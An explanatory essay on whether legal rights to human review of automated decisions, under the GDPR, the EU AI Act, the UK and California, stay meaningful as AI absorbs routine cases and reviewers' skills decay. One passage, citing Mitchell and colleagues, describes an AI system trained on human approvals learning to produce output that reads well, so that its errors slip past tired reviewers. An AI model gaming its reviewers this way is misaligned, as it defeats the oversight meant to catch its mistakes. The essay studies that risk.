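# Can a right to human review survive without practised human reviewers?

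## What is a right to human review, and what does the law ask of the reviewer?

A right to human review, or review right, entitles a person to have a decision made wholly or partly by a computer system reconsidered by a human who can change it. Lawmakers have mostly attached such rights to decisions that organisations make in large numbers and that significantly affect people, such as those about welfare claims, loans, job applications, insurance cover and the suspension of online accounts. The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which took effect in May 2018.

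Some critics doubt that these rights can remain useful. They argue that reviewers learn to judge by deciding ordinary cases, so if AI takes over those cases, the right may still exist in law while fewer people have the skill to carry out the review. The strength of this argument depends first on what lawmakers have required of the reviewer.

Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, applied for federal housing assistance and was refused after an automated background check that crawled the web for data flagged her. The refusal stood until "one conscientious human being" checked the result and found that the flag was an error. In this account, Taylor depended on one person's diligence, whereas a right to human review is supposed to let her demand that check.

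The refusal in Taylor's case was a first-instance decision, meaning the original decision before any review or appeal. The case was probably also routine, of a kind that an office decides in large numbers. Organisations hand routine cases to AI first because, as Huq explains, machine prediction works where there are many decisions and enough past data to learn from. Welfare claims, hiring, and the predictions behind bail and sentencing meet these conditions, but many disputes that go to trial do not.

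Whoever reopened Taylor's file belonged to the reviewer pool, which here means all the people who are both able and available to review a given kind of decision. This can exclude a retired caseworker, who may be able but unavailable, and a new recruit, who may be available but not yet able. Ability depends largely on unaided skill, which is how well a person does the task without seeing the AI's output. A reviewer who cannot tell a sound housing file from a bad one without the AI has little basis for questioning its answer.

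Even skilled reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or to miss what it fails to flag. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that mammogram readers at every level of experience did worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Review can therefore fail because the reviewer lacks the knowledge to spot an error, or knows better and goes along with the machine anyway. Training people to be sceptical of the machine helps with the second problem but does very little for the first.

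### How far review rights have spread

Review rights have spread beyond Europe. *The right to human decision*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed one, and estimates that together the endorsers govern most of the world's population. Many of the endorsements, however, are in AI ethics guidelines, which a person refused a loan cannot enforce in court. In the United States, much of the movement has come through individual cases and state laws. Huq points to a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. He also observed in 2020 that no jurisdiction had precisely defined what the right entails.

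*The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest an AI's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of AI and have a human decide instead, and a right that excludes machines from certain decisions altogether. The paper treats these as alternatives for the person affected, but they also have different consequences for reviewers. Where the law excludes machines, people still decide cases at first instance and so get practice. Where people can opt out, the amount of practice depends on how many do. A right to contest leaves humans only the cases that somebody complains about, which may be few and are unlikely to be typical. Most of the European provisions are rights to contest.

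### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may still automate such decisions where a contract makes it necessary, where a law authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, they must give the person at least "the right to obtain human intervention", to express their point of view and to contest the decision. The article does not describe the human who intervenes.

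Europe's data protection authorities set out what the reviewer must do in guidelines that they finalised in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must look at all the relevant data, including anything new that the person supplies. The authorities applied much the same test to whether a decision is solely automated in the first place. An organisation cannot escape Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the system produces, because a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The standard of competence therefore also helps to determine whether the person affected has a right to review at all.

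A reviewer can have the authority to override a decision without the competence to do it well, or the reverse. The Supervisor's paper describes Poland's job centres, which from 2014 to 2019 used an algorithm to sort the unemployed into three categories of support. Advisers had the formal power to override it, but they had heavy workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. To use that power effectively, advisers needed both the knowledge to recognise a misclassified jobseeker and managers who would let them act on it.

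Article 22 may change, though apparently by less than the European Commission wanted. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to turn it from a right not to face automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, drew back from this proposal. The digital-rights network EDRi, in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the article's structure. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a letter in the German parliament's lobby register, complained that the Council's second draft was practically no different from current law. Because the two lobbies have opposed aims, they are probably right that little has changed.

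One change in the Council's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is relevant to reviewers. The draft keeps the right to human intervention, but its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, add that an organisation may automate a decision that a contract requires even if a human could have taken it. If that clarification becomes law, companies will find it easier to automate first-instance decisions, while the people affected will keep the same right to human intervention afterwards. The critics are worried about roughly this combination.

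The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it the same day in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times reported that talks with the European Parliament would begin once its members had agreed their own position (*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The existing wording of Article 22 remains the law until the two institutions agree on a common text.

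The EU's AI Act has the most explicit competence clause, but as of December 2026 the clause does not yet apply. Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk AI system, to assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". High-risk systems include those that help to decide on public benefits, creditworthiness, recruitment and asylum. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them a few days before then. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, dates that regulation to 27 July 2026. The new date for these uses is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. For systems that form part of regulated products, the date is August 2028.

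Even once it applies, Article 26(2) will not create a right to review. It concerns the people who oversee the system while it runs, and a person whose claim was refused cannot use it to get the claim reopened. The Act does give that person a right to an explanation of the AI's part in the decision, which may help in an appeal under another law. Its recitals single out "AI literacy", which suggests what legislators meant by competence. A deployer could reasonably conclude that an overseer should understand the system's limits and know how to stop it. The Act gives deployers little guidance on whether the overseer should also be able to decide the claim alone.

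Two narrower EU laws do provide for review. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, lets users complain when an online platform removes their content or suspends their account. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide those complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not by automated means alone, so software may still do much of the deciding.

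The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. They may ask for a review of decisions such as a refusal of pay or the suspension of an account, and the platform must answer within two weeks. Those who oversee the automated systems must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must be protected from dismissal for doing this work. Only a human may decide to terminate a worker's account. The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people for effective oversight, so it comes closer than most of these laws to regulating the pool of reviewers as well as the individual reviewer. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and a courier's legal position still depends on how, and how promptly, the national legislature has done so.

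### Britain and California

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has since rewritten it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act lets organisations automate significant decisions more freely than before, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Parliament left "meaningful" largely undefined and gave ministers the power to specify by regulation what does or does not qualify. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, says the Act's data protection provisions are all in force.

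That regulator has said more than Parliament about the reviewer. In *Human review*, a page of guidance for organisations that use AI, it expects reviewers to have "appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence" to challenge decisions. It says employers should check reviewers' qualifications, train them, give them a manageable caseload and log every override with the reasons for it. Of the four qualities, only experience cannot come from a course or a job description, and the guidance does not specify where reviewers are to get it.

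California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on the ground of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional who is "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may do so, and only after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. This keeps humans in the initial decision, but only for adverse decisions. An insurer can still let software approve the straightforward requests and send a doctor only those it would otherwise turn down, so the doctor sees an unrepresentative sample of cases.

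### Who keeps the competence up?

None of these laws sets out how reviewers are to maintain their competence. They describe the reviewer as qualified, competent or holding the necessary training at the time of the review. They do not require reviewers to decide a minimum number of cases without the machine or to take periodic tests of unaided skill. Regulators of pilots and nuclear reactor operators do write practice rules of this kind.

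A lawyer could argue that no separate rule on fading skill is necessary, because a reviewer who has lost the skill is no longer competent and the organisation is in breach whatever the cause. That seems to be a correct reading of the texts, and it could matter in a lawsuit. But diplomas, job titles and certificates of attendance don't change when skill fades, so an organisation that never measures how its reviewers perform without the AI cannot know when they fall below the standard, and neither can the person whose appeal they reject.

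California's licensing requirement helps maintain doctors' skills, because they must complete continuing education to renew a licence. But that education is teaching rather than practice, and a doctor can remain licensed for years without seeing a patient who has the condition at issue.

Guidance goes a little further than legislation. The Supervisor's paper, which disclaims any legal interpretation, recommends expertise in the field, regular audits, and test items that an employer plants in the work to keep people alert. The minimum training it recommends is mostly about the system itself, including how it works, how it tends to fail, and which controls the operator has. One suggestion, that operators record their own decision before they see the system's, would exercise the underlying skill, but the paper offers it chiefly as a way to detect automation bias.

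The British guidance suggests switching to manual processing as one option if a system fails, which assumes that staff can still process cases manually. Its advice on caseload is about overload, so an employer who gives a reviewer only two cases a month is following it.

An employer can also meet all of these clauses by hiring people who learned the work elsewhere. A bank that automates its lending can hire reviewers who spent ten years approving loans at another bank, and they will be competent by any of the definitions above. This works as long as some other bank still has people approving loans.

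## Why would review fail if AI took over the routine cases?

The critics ask what happens once every bank has automated its lending, and their argument covers any kind of decision that organisations make in bulk. It runs as follows:

1. A review right is worth having only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong decision.
2. People gain that ability, and keep it, by deciding ordinary cases.
3. Organisations hand the ordinary cases to AI first.
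4. Nothing else gives people the practice they lose.
5. So the ability to review shrinks, while the right to review stays on the books.

Only the first premise is normative, because it concerns what the right is for. The next three are empirical, and they could be true of medical scans but false of parking fines. The argument needs the premise about other sources of practice, because an employer who kept staff in practice some other way could automate every routine case without harming review. The conclusion says that the right remains in law because none of the laws described above lapses when reviewers lose their skill.

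Some people will reject the first premise, because a woman refused a benefit may want another person to hear her out, even one who lacks the skill to spot a mistake. Europe's data protection authorities evidently want more than that, since they ask for a reviewer with the competence to change the decision. Some mistakes also take more skill to spot than others. In the Arkansas housing case, whoever cleared Catherine Taylor seems to have needed diligence more than long experience. The argument is strongest where an error looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't decided many similar cases, such as a disability assessment that gives slightly too little weight to one medical report.

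### How ordinary cases teach people to review

The worry that people lose a skill by watching a machine do the work is older than modern AI. In "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how this could happen to operators of industrial plants. An experienced operator moves a plant's output smoothly to a new level with as few adjustments as possible, while a novice overshoots and undershoots. This skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent long enough monitoring an automatic system may have become a novice again.

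Bainbridge also observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. Contested cases would similarly become harder for a reviewer who sees no others.

Bainbridge distinguished the manual skill of taking over a process from the cognitive skill of diagnosing what has gone wrong with it. Reviewing is nearly all diagnosis, so only her point about cognitive skill applies here. An officer who has decided a thousand disability claims knows what an ordinary one looks like, which missing documents don't matter and which usually indicate a problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight in similar terms. The overseer needs access to the relevant clues, has to notice them, and has to interpret them correctly. Experience shapes the interpretation,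 and feedback on past outcomes can improve it. People who decide cases for a living gain that experience through their work, and they get some feedback when a claimant appeals or new evidence comes in.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2019) applied this worry to the courts in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*. One of her examples is a pilot that an Estonian team was reportedly designing for contract disputes over €7,000 or less. A program would analyse the parties' documents and reach a decision, and a party who disagreed could appeal to a human judge. Whether or not Estonia ever ran the pilot, it illustrates the worry because judges would see these small disputes only on appeal.

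Crootof warns that people who trust such a system too much will come to depend on it and lose skill, unless it gives them reason to keep using their judgement. Ideally, she writes, the system would fail often enough to keep judges engaged without harming the people whose cases it got wrong, though she concedes this will be difficult. Her evidence on fading skill comes from an article about airline pilots, so it applies to judges only by analogy, and she notes that a court, unlike a pilot in flight, can pause when something goes wrong. The extra time helps a judge who knows the field, but one who has never handled an ordinary contract claim may not know what to look for.

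Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task on their own. They sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". Critics of automated decisions do not need to go this far, because review would fail if people stopped deciding ordinary cases, even if supervising a machine did no harm itself. The paper's evidence is also mostly about a different situation, in which people use AI for their own work and approve its steps as it goes along. It includes programmers' accounts of losing touch with the code they must check, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot.

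Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. This is a good reason to think that overseeing agents is hard, but a weaker reason to think that the loss of skill will last. That question needs experiments on forgetting and relearning.

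Gaube and colleagues are more cautious. They write that using AI systems "may undermine the expertise needed to oversee them", and that as the systems improve, people may have fewer opportunities and weaker incentives to become experts. Both 2026 papers draw on Bainbridge, so their agreement with her is not independent confirmation. Finding out whether she was right about reviewers requires studies of people whose work has changed.

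### Why the ordinary cases go first, and whether anything could replace them

The premise that AI takes the routine work first is the least controversial, given Huq's point about past data. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) also expect agents to take over routine work and leave people the unusual cases. They point out that this threatens the apprenticeship through which juniors learn.

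Managers cannot easily avoid the problem by spreading automation evenly across tasks. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that people will lose one narrow skill because it is always the first they delegate.

There is no sure remedy, partly because people have a good reason to delegate that task first, as this frees the most attention for difficult judgements.

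Automation is also often partial. A caseworker who sees the AI's suggestion before deciding still handles ordinary files, although she may do less of the thinking. Other systems send people only the cases with the most uncertain results. People still get practice, but on an unrepresentative selection of cases, and the arrangement depends on the system estimating its uncertainty accurately.

It is less clear whether anything could replace the lost practice. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) proposes a university course in which students do some work by hand and regularly look for errors the teacher has planted. The paper describes this as a bet and notes that pilots' manual skills declined despite far more training than the course would provide. Students on a weekly timetable are also easier to keep in practice than caseworkers with a backlog.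 The idea is plausible enough that the critics can't assume their fourth premise, but it needs a trial with working reviewers.

### Three ways to lose reviewers

Skill decay affects the people already in post. It can begin as soon as they stop deciding cases, and it probably shows within months or a few years, depending on the skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, explains that each act of delegation may be reasonable, but together they erode the skill. According to the paper, this is the most visible kind of loss, because people do worse on assessments they used to pass, and in principle the simplest to treat, because an employer can have them decide cases again. Both points hold only if somebody tested the staff beforehand, which the review laws don't require.

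Never-skilling takes longer to show, because for some years the reviewers will have learned the work before the AI arrived. Bainbridge saw this in the automated plants of her day, whose supervisors had once run them by hand. She reported a concern, quoted in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. The paper describes the same risk in computer security, where newcomers may learn to operate powerful agents without the knowledge to correct them.

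The delay depends on how long people normally work before they become reviewers. Suppose a benefits office appoints reviewers after ten years of casework, and in 2027 it automates all its ordinary claims. The reviewers it appoints in 2032 will have had five years of ordinary cases, and those it appoints in 2037 will have had none. Nobody's own performance has to get worse during that decade, so an office that tested each person every year for signs of decline could miss the problem.

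Posts and careers can also disappear. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) describes how this might happen in American medicine, beginning with malpractice law. Once a diagnostic system demonstrably outperforms doctors, a hospital that doesn't use it falls below the legal standard of care, and a doctor who overrules it takes a serious legal risk. At first hospitals keep their doctors to double-check the machine, and so pay for both. Insurers then look for savings, and each remaining doctor has to check more cases a day. An overloaded doctor can still catch an absurd answer, such as the suggestion by IBM's Watson on a television quiz show that Toronto was a US city. But Froomkin and colleagues doubt that the doctor would often notice subtle errors, and they think hospitals and insurers may eventually remove doctors from diagnosis altogether.

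Medical students then avoid the speciality, and hiring committees spend their money elsewhere. Froomkin and colleagues worry mainly about the effect on the AI. When a new type of scanner arrives, experts must label its images before a system can learn from them, and by then those experts may "no longer exist". A patient who wanted a human to check a diagnosis would need the same experts.

Their evidence on careers is mixed. They cite a survey at 17 Canadian medical schools in which fear of AI put many students off radiology, but also figures showing that in 2017–18 diagnostic radiology in the United States attracted its highest share of applicants since 2010. Their legal mechanism is largely American, although they think cost alone could have much the same effect.

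An employer can abolish posts in a single budget round, and students may avoid a field even earlier because they expect its jobs to disappear. Rebuilding takes much longer, since universities have to reopen courses and find teachers, and graduates then need years of experience. Even if the posts survive, they can attract fewer good candidates. Crootof, drawing on work by Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, suggests that if judging comes to look like applying rules mechanically, the "appeal of being a human judge may dwindle".

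These losses make one another harder to repair. An office can restore its caseworkers' skill with practice as long as it still has caseworkers, and it can train newcomers as long as someone experienced is there to correct them. Once the posts are gone, it has no caseworkers to retrain and no one to teach new ones.

### Why a claimant's own right cannot repair the pool

An appeals body might recruit its reviewers from fifty benefits offices, each with twenty caseworkers. If one office automates its claims and lets its caseworkers go, the appeals body can still recruit from the 980 in the other offices, and that office's manager can truthfully say that she employed only one caseworker in fifty. Once forty offices have done the same, only 200 caseworkers remain. Each manager's decision was defensible, and nobody can attribute the loss to any single one.

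Economists would call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the decision, and Froomkin and colleagues discuss medical AI in those terms. Hospitals that employ diagnosticians also maintain expertise that benefits medicine as a whole, and nobody pays them for doing so. The benefits offices likewise trained future reviewers as a by-product of deciding claims, and the training stopped when the offices switched to a cheaper way of deciding them.

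A claimant's right concerns only her own decision. She can ask for a person to review it, but she has no say in whether the office kept its junior staff working on ordinary claims five years earlier. If she persuaded a court that her reviewer was incompetent, the office would have to find a better one. It would probably hire that person from another organisation, leaving that organisation with one fewer reviewer.

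When a claimant wins her case, it does little for the next claimant, because it gives one reviewer one more contested case to learn from, which can't replace regular practice on ordinary ones. Reviewers also usually see the machine's answer before they form their own view, and checking an answer probably doesn't maintain the same skill as working one out.

A person who is refused often will not know that the review failed, because a wrong refusal looks the same to her as a right one. As reviewers lose skill, they may overturn fewer decisions, and managers could take the lower figure as a sign that the AI has improved. Mitchell and colleagues describe another danger when developers train the system on human approvals. If tired or unskilled people approve whatever reads well, the system learns to produce output that reads well, and its errors become harder to catch.

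Individual review is also poorly suited to catching errors that affect everyone. Crootof notes that designers of mixed human and AI courts intend people to step in for exceptional cases. But when social attitudes change, a rule that once seemed fair can start to produce unfair results in many cases, none of which looks exceptional. A judge who decided such cases every week might notice the pattern, but a reviewer who sees one a month would have little to compare it with.

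The presence of a reviewer could reduce the public dissatisfaction that might otherwise force a correction. Crootof cites a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman, which found that people regard automated decisions as less legitimate unless humans oversee them. If people respond that way to the mere presence of a reviewer, an organisation can win their acceptance without checking that the reviewer still catches mistakes.

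## How do skills fade, and does checking a machine's work keep them alive?

The critics' second premise is that people gain and keep the ability to review by deciding ordinary cases. Psychologists have studied part of this since the early 1900s. They have good evidence that people lose skills they don't use, although how much depends on the skill and how thoroughly they learned it. It is much less certain whether checking an answer exercises the same skill as working one out.

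### How much skill people lose, and how soon

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled the results of about 50 articles. In a typical study, researchers trained adults on a task, tested them, and tested them again after days or months without practice. The paper expressed the change in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. If a group loses one standard deviation, its average member now performs about as well as someone who ranked 84th out of 100 at the end of training.

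Across all the studies the average loss was 0.95 standard deviations. The headline result is that people lose almost nothing on the day of training and about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. The detailed results are less tidy. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, a doctoral dissertation, reprints them by length of gap:

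| Time without practice | Average loss (standard deviations) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | none | 3 |
| 1 to 7 days | 1.01 | 89 |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 | 13 |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 | 19 |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 | 33 |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 | 7 |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 | 11 |
| More than a year | 1.27 | 3 |

In the table, people appear to remember more after two months than after two weeks. The researchers who tested people after two months probably used mostly different tasks, so the rows compare tasks as well as times. The figure for more than a year is 1.27 rather than 1.4, and it is based on three results. Half of all the results come from gaps of a week or less, but caseworkers who hand their ordinary cases to a machine may not decide one themselves for years.

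Training for real jobs seems to last better. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis of 111 results, puts the average loss at 0.38. For gaps of more than a day, the losses ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the gap.

Arthur and colleagues found that people lost more skill on tasks scored for accuracy (1.00) than on tasks scored for speed (0.32). They also lost more on cognitive tasks (1.15), which involve problem-solving and decisions, than on physical ones (0.75). This is discouraging for reviewers, because deciding a benefit claim is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters most.

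Their explanation for the accuracy result is that people quickly reach a perfect score on many tasks but keep learning afterwards. A trainer who stops at the first perfect score may think a trainee has mastered something she has only just learned. Some psychologists had expected mental skills to last longer than physical ones, because people can rehearse them in their heads during a break from the task. Arthur and colleagues left out studies in which people did so, and predicted that without rehearsal physical skills would last longer. Reviewers who read and discuss decisions are rehearsing, so they may lose less skill than these figures suggest.

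The gap between cognitive and physical tasks is also less clear than it looks, because 95 of the 109 results for cognitive tasks measured accuracy, compared with 50 of the 69 for physical tasks. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a difference between accuracy and speed, and there were too few results to separate the two effects. Some of the cognitive tasks were also very different from casework. Tatel notes that earlier meta-analyses included memorising nonsense syllables and detecting letters. Laboratory studies supplied 88 per cent of the data.

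Researchers now have far more data, but it covers skills with a physical component, such as resuscitation, surgery and flying. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which pools 457 reports, estimates that people lose 0.08 standard deviations of accuracy for each month without practice. At that rate, they lose half the accuracy they gained from training in about six and a half months. Speed lasts about twice as long.

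Tatel's earlier analysis of the same literature gives reasons to expect a slower decline at work. On real-world tasks, people lost accuracy at about 0.05 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.16 on artificial laboratory tasks. Those who had occasional chances to perform the task kept more of their accuracy. People also kept complex skills better than simple ones, which Tatel suggests is because complex tasks demand more attention during learning. If this carries over to judgement, a reviewer's skill should outlast most of the skills in the table, but we can't use these studies to estimate how many months a disability assessor's skill would last.

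Most of the people in these studies were also beginners. *Competence retention in safety-critical professions*, a 2020 review by Vlasblom and colleagues, covers 40 articles from 2010 onwards, 39 of them medical. It reports that novices who never practised after their initial training lost skill faster than novices who did, and faster than people with some experience. Psychologists use the word overlearning for practice that continues after a person can already do the task. Several older reviews rated it among the strongest protections against forgetting, although Arthur and colleagues had too few studies to confirm this. An officer who has decided claims for ten years has overlearned the work far more than any laboratory volunteer. She may still be a capable reviewer several years after she stops, while a colleague who had six months of casework before the AI arrived may not be.

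Relearning a skill is much quicker than learning it. Tatel describes one of the earliest experiments, in which a psychologist named Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for more than two years, and then retrained over 11 days. He and other early experimenters typically restarted below their old level but regained it faster than they had first reached it. An office could probably restore its caseworkers' lapsed skills in weeks rather than years, if it notices the lapse. Until then, out-of-practice caseworkers hear claimants' appeals, and a reviewer who hears one contested case a month may never get enough attempts in a row to recover.

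### What ordinary cases can and can't teach

Caseworkers can lose a skill only if casework taught it to them. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors in intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied experts such as fire commanders, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available clues to predict the outcome, and the expert needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn what the clues mean. Chess meets both conditions, and long-range political forecasting meets neither. Without these conditions, experience can still make people more confident, so an expert's certainty is a poor guide to whether she is right.

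Ordinary casework often fails the feedback condition. A loan officer learns which of her approved loans went bad, usually a year or more later, but never whether the people she refused would have repaid. A benefits officer hears about some wrongful refusals through appeals, but hardly anyone appeals against being paid too much. Kahneman and Klein cited a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that found expertise among accountants and livestock judges, but poor performance among experienced court judges and personnel selectors. Hiring is also one of the areas where legislators have been keenest to put a competent human in charge.

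This limits the critics' argument. If years of routine decisions have mostly made a recruiter surer of her first impressions, then the reviewer pool loses very little skill when AI takes over those decisions. The right to her review would also have been worth less than it appeared before AI was involved, which weakens the case for defending that right by keeping things as they were.

Much casework is better than hiring in this respect, however. Somebody can look up whether a claimant's income is over the threshold, or whether a medical report covers the period of the claim. A trainee whose supervisor corrects her draft the same afternoon gets prompt feedback, though it teaches her to agree with a supervisor who may be consistently wrong. The second premise therefore holds best for decisions that apply fairly definite rules to varied facts, and worst for predictions about people. Many decisions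 involve both. An assessor may be expert at reading a medical file but no better than chance at predicting whether the patient will manage a full day at work.

Arthur and colleagues also cite earlier work that linked missing or inadequate feedback to greater skill loss. A reviewer whose own decisions nobody checks may stay just as confident while her accuracy declines.

### Is reviewing itself practice?

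Reviewers still read files, weigh evidence and think about the rules. If that maintains their judgement, automating the first decision does much less harm than critics suppose.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, consider this question for any organisation that relies on people to check automated work. They focus on people's ability to detect a particular kind of error without the automated checker, and they treat producing an answer and judging one as separate activities that may need separate skills. In their view, an organisation can keep the ability to check without keeping every task through which people originally learned it, perhaps by using simulations, exercises and independent diagnosis instead. They cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific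 skills, but add that designed exercises may not reproduce the range of cases people meet in routine work.

Older research on memory gives some support to the idea that people keep the ability to judge an answer longer than the ability to produce one. Psychologists distinguish recall, in which a person comes up with the answer, from recognition, in which she picks it out. In Arthur and colleagues' data, people lost less on tests of recognition (0.85) than on tests of recall (0.96). But the difference is small, and a recognition test usually includes the right answer among the options. A reviewer sees a single answer, which may be wrong, along with reasons that may sound convincing.

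Arthur and colleagues also found that people lost far less skill when the later test took place under the same conditions as the original training (0.94 against 2.07). Trainers conclude that people should practise a skill in the way they will use it. If so, the best way to prepare reviewers is to have them review. Someone who has only ever decided cases from scratch would still have to learn to assess another person's reasoning, which is a problem for critics who treat deciding as the only proper training. But the evidence is thin, because only four results came from changed conditions, and the change could be as slight as a different room.

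Reviewing may not be enough practice, mainly because the machine has already done part of the work. An officer deciding a claim has to notice which facts matter, find the rule that fits them and reach a conclusion, but to approve a finished decision she only has to find nothing wrong with it. She practises the full skill when she suspects an error and works out the correct answer herself, which will happen rarely if the machine is usually right.

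Help can also steer people away from an answer they would have found alone. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment in which 758 knowledge workers did management-consulting tasks with or without AI. On 18 tasks within the AI's abilities, those who used it did more work, and did it better. On a task the researchers chose because it lay outside those abilities, AI users were 19 per cent less likely to reach the correct solution than people working unaided. Tsipursky points out that nobody in the experiment had lost any professional knowledge. The result suggests that an experienced reviewer who works with a good system every day could get little practice in solving the cases it gets wrong.

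Reviewers would regain most of that practice if they recorded their own decision before seeing the machine's, as the European Data Protection Supervisor suggests. But this takes nearly as long as deciding the case without the machine, so a manager who bought the system to save time will be tempted to show reviewers its answer first.

Gan and Gan explain why a manager might knowingly give in to this temptation. In their model, human skill adds less when the automated checker is good, so an organisation that weighs costs against errors will pay for less practice as the checker improves. In one numerical example, the organisation with the better checker detects 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works, against 86.8 per cent for the organisation with the worst one. When the checkers first fail, the first organisation detects only 21.5 per cent and the second 75 per cent. Gan and Gan chose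 these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to estimate what happens in real offices. The example shows that an organisation could let its reviewers' skill decline without anyone being careless, because the loss does not appear in its results as long as the machine works.

### Do hard cases sharpen reviewers?

Some reviewers will still decide cases in full, but only the contested ones. A few of these could arguably train a reviewer better than many routine claims. The claimant has usually explained what she thinks went wrong, and there may be new evidence and a lawyer on the other side, so the reviewer can't rely on habit. If Tatel is right, complex tasks also hold people's attention and so stay with them longer.

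Contested cases don't show what is normal. Suppose that six in ten disability claims arrive with a medical report that leaves out how the claimant copes at home, and that the omission almost never matters. An officer who handles ordinary claims soon learns to ignore it. A reviewer who sees only appeals will find the same omission in about six in ten of her files and, with no undisputed files for comparison, could easily conclude that it is a sign of a bad decision. She will also get a distorted idea of how often the machine is wrong, because people who appeal have more reason than others to think it was wrong.

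Kahneman and Klein's conditions support the same conclusion. A case is often hard because the clues conflict, so hard cases are a poor way to learn what the clues usually mean. They also provide poor feedback, since reasonable people may still disagree about the answer after the appeal. A reviewer who already knows the ordinary case can learn a great deal from a difficult one, much as a doctor who has seen hundreds of healthy patients learns from an unusual scan. It is harder to see how a newcomer would. Contested cases may therefore keep experienced reviewers sharp for some years and still fail to train their successors.

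This argument rests on how people learn in general, and an experiment could overturn it. An appeals body could randomly assign new reviewers to either appeals alone or a mix of appeals and ordinary claims, then after a year test both groups on the same files without the AI's answer. Gan and Gan looked for evidence in medicine, aviation and academic peer review, and found none that isolates the effect of a change in practice on people's later ability to detect errors unaided. They propose a study that would follow work records and test scores over time.

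### What trials of learning with AI have found

Recent trials address the narrower question of whether people who do a task with AI's help learn to do it without. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which Shen and Tamkin, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code.

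That last result matters most here, because a reviewer's job is to diagnose errors. The trial was small, however, and tested what people had learned from a single task. According to Gan and Gan, results also varied with how the engineers used the assistant, so the 50 per cent average combines people who let the AI do the work with people who used it in ways that still taught them something.

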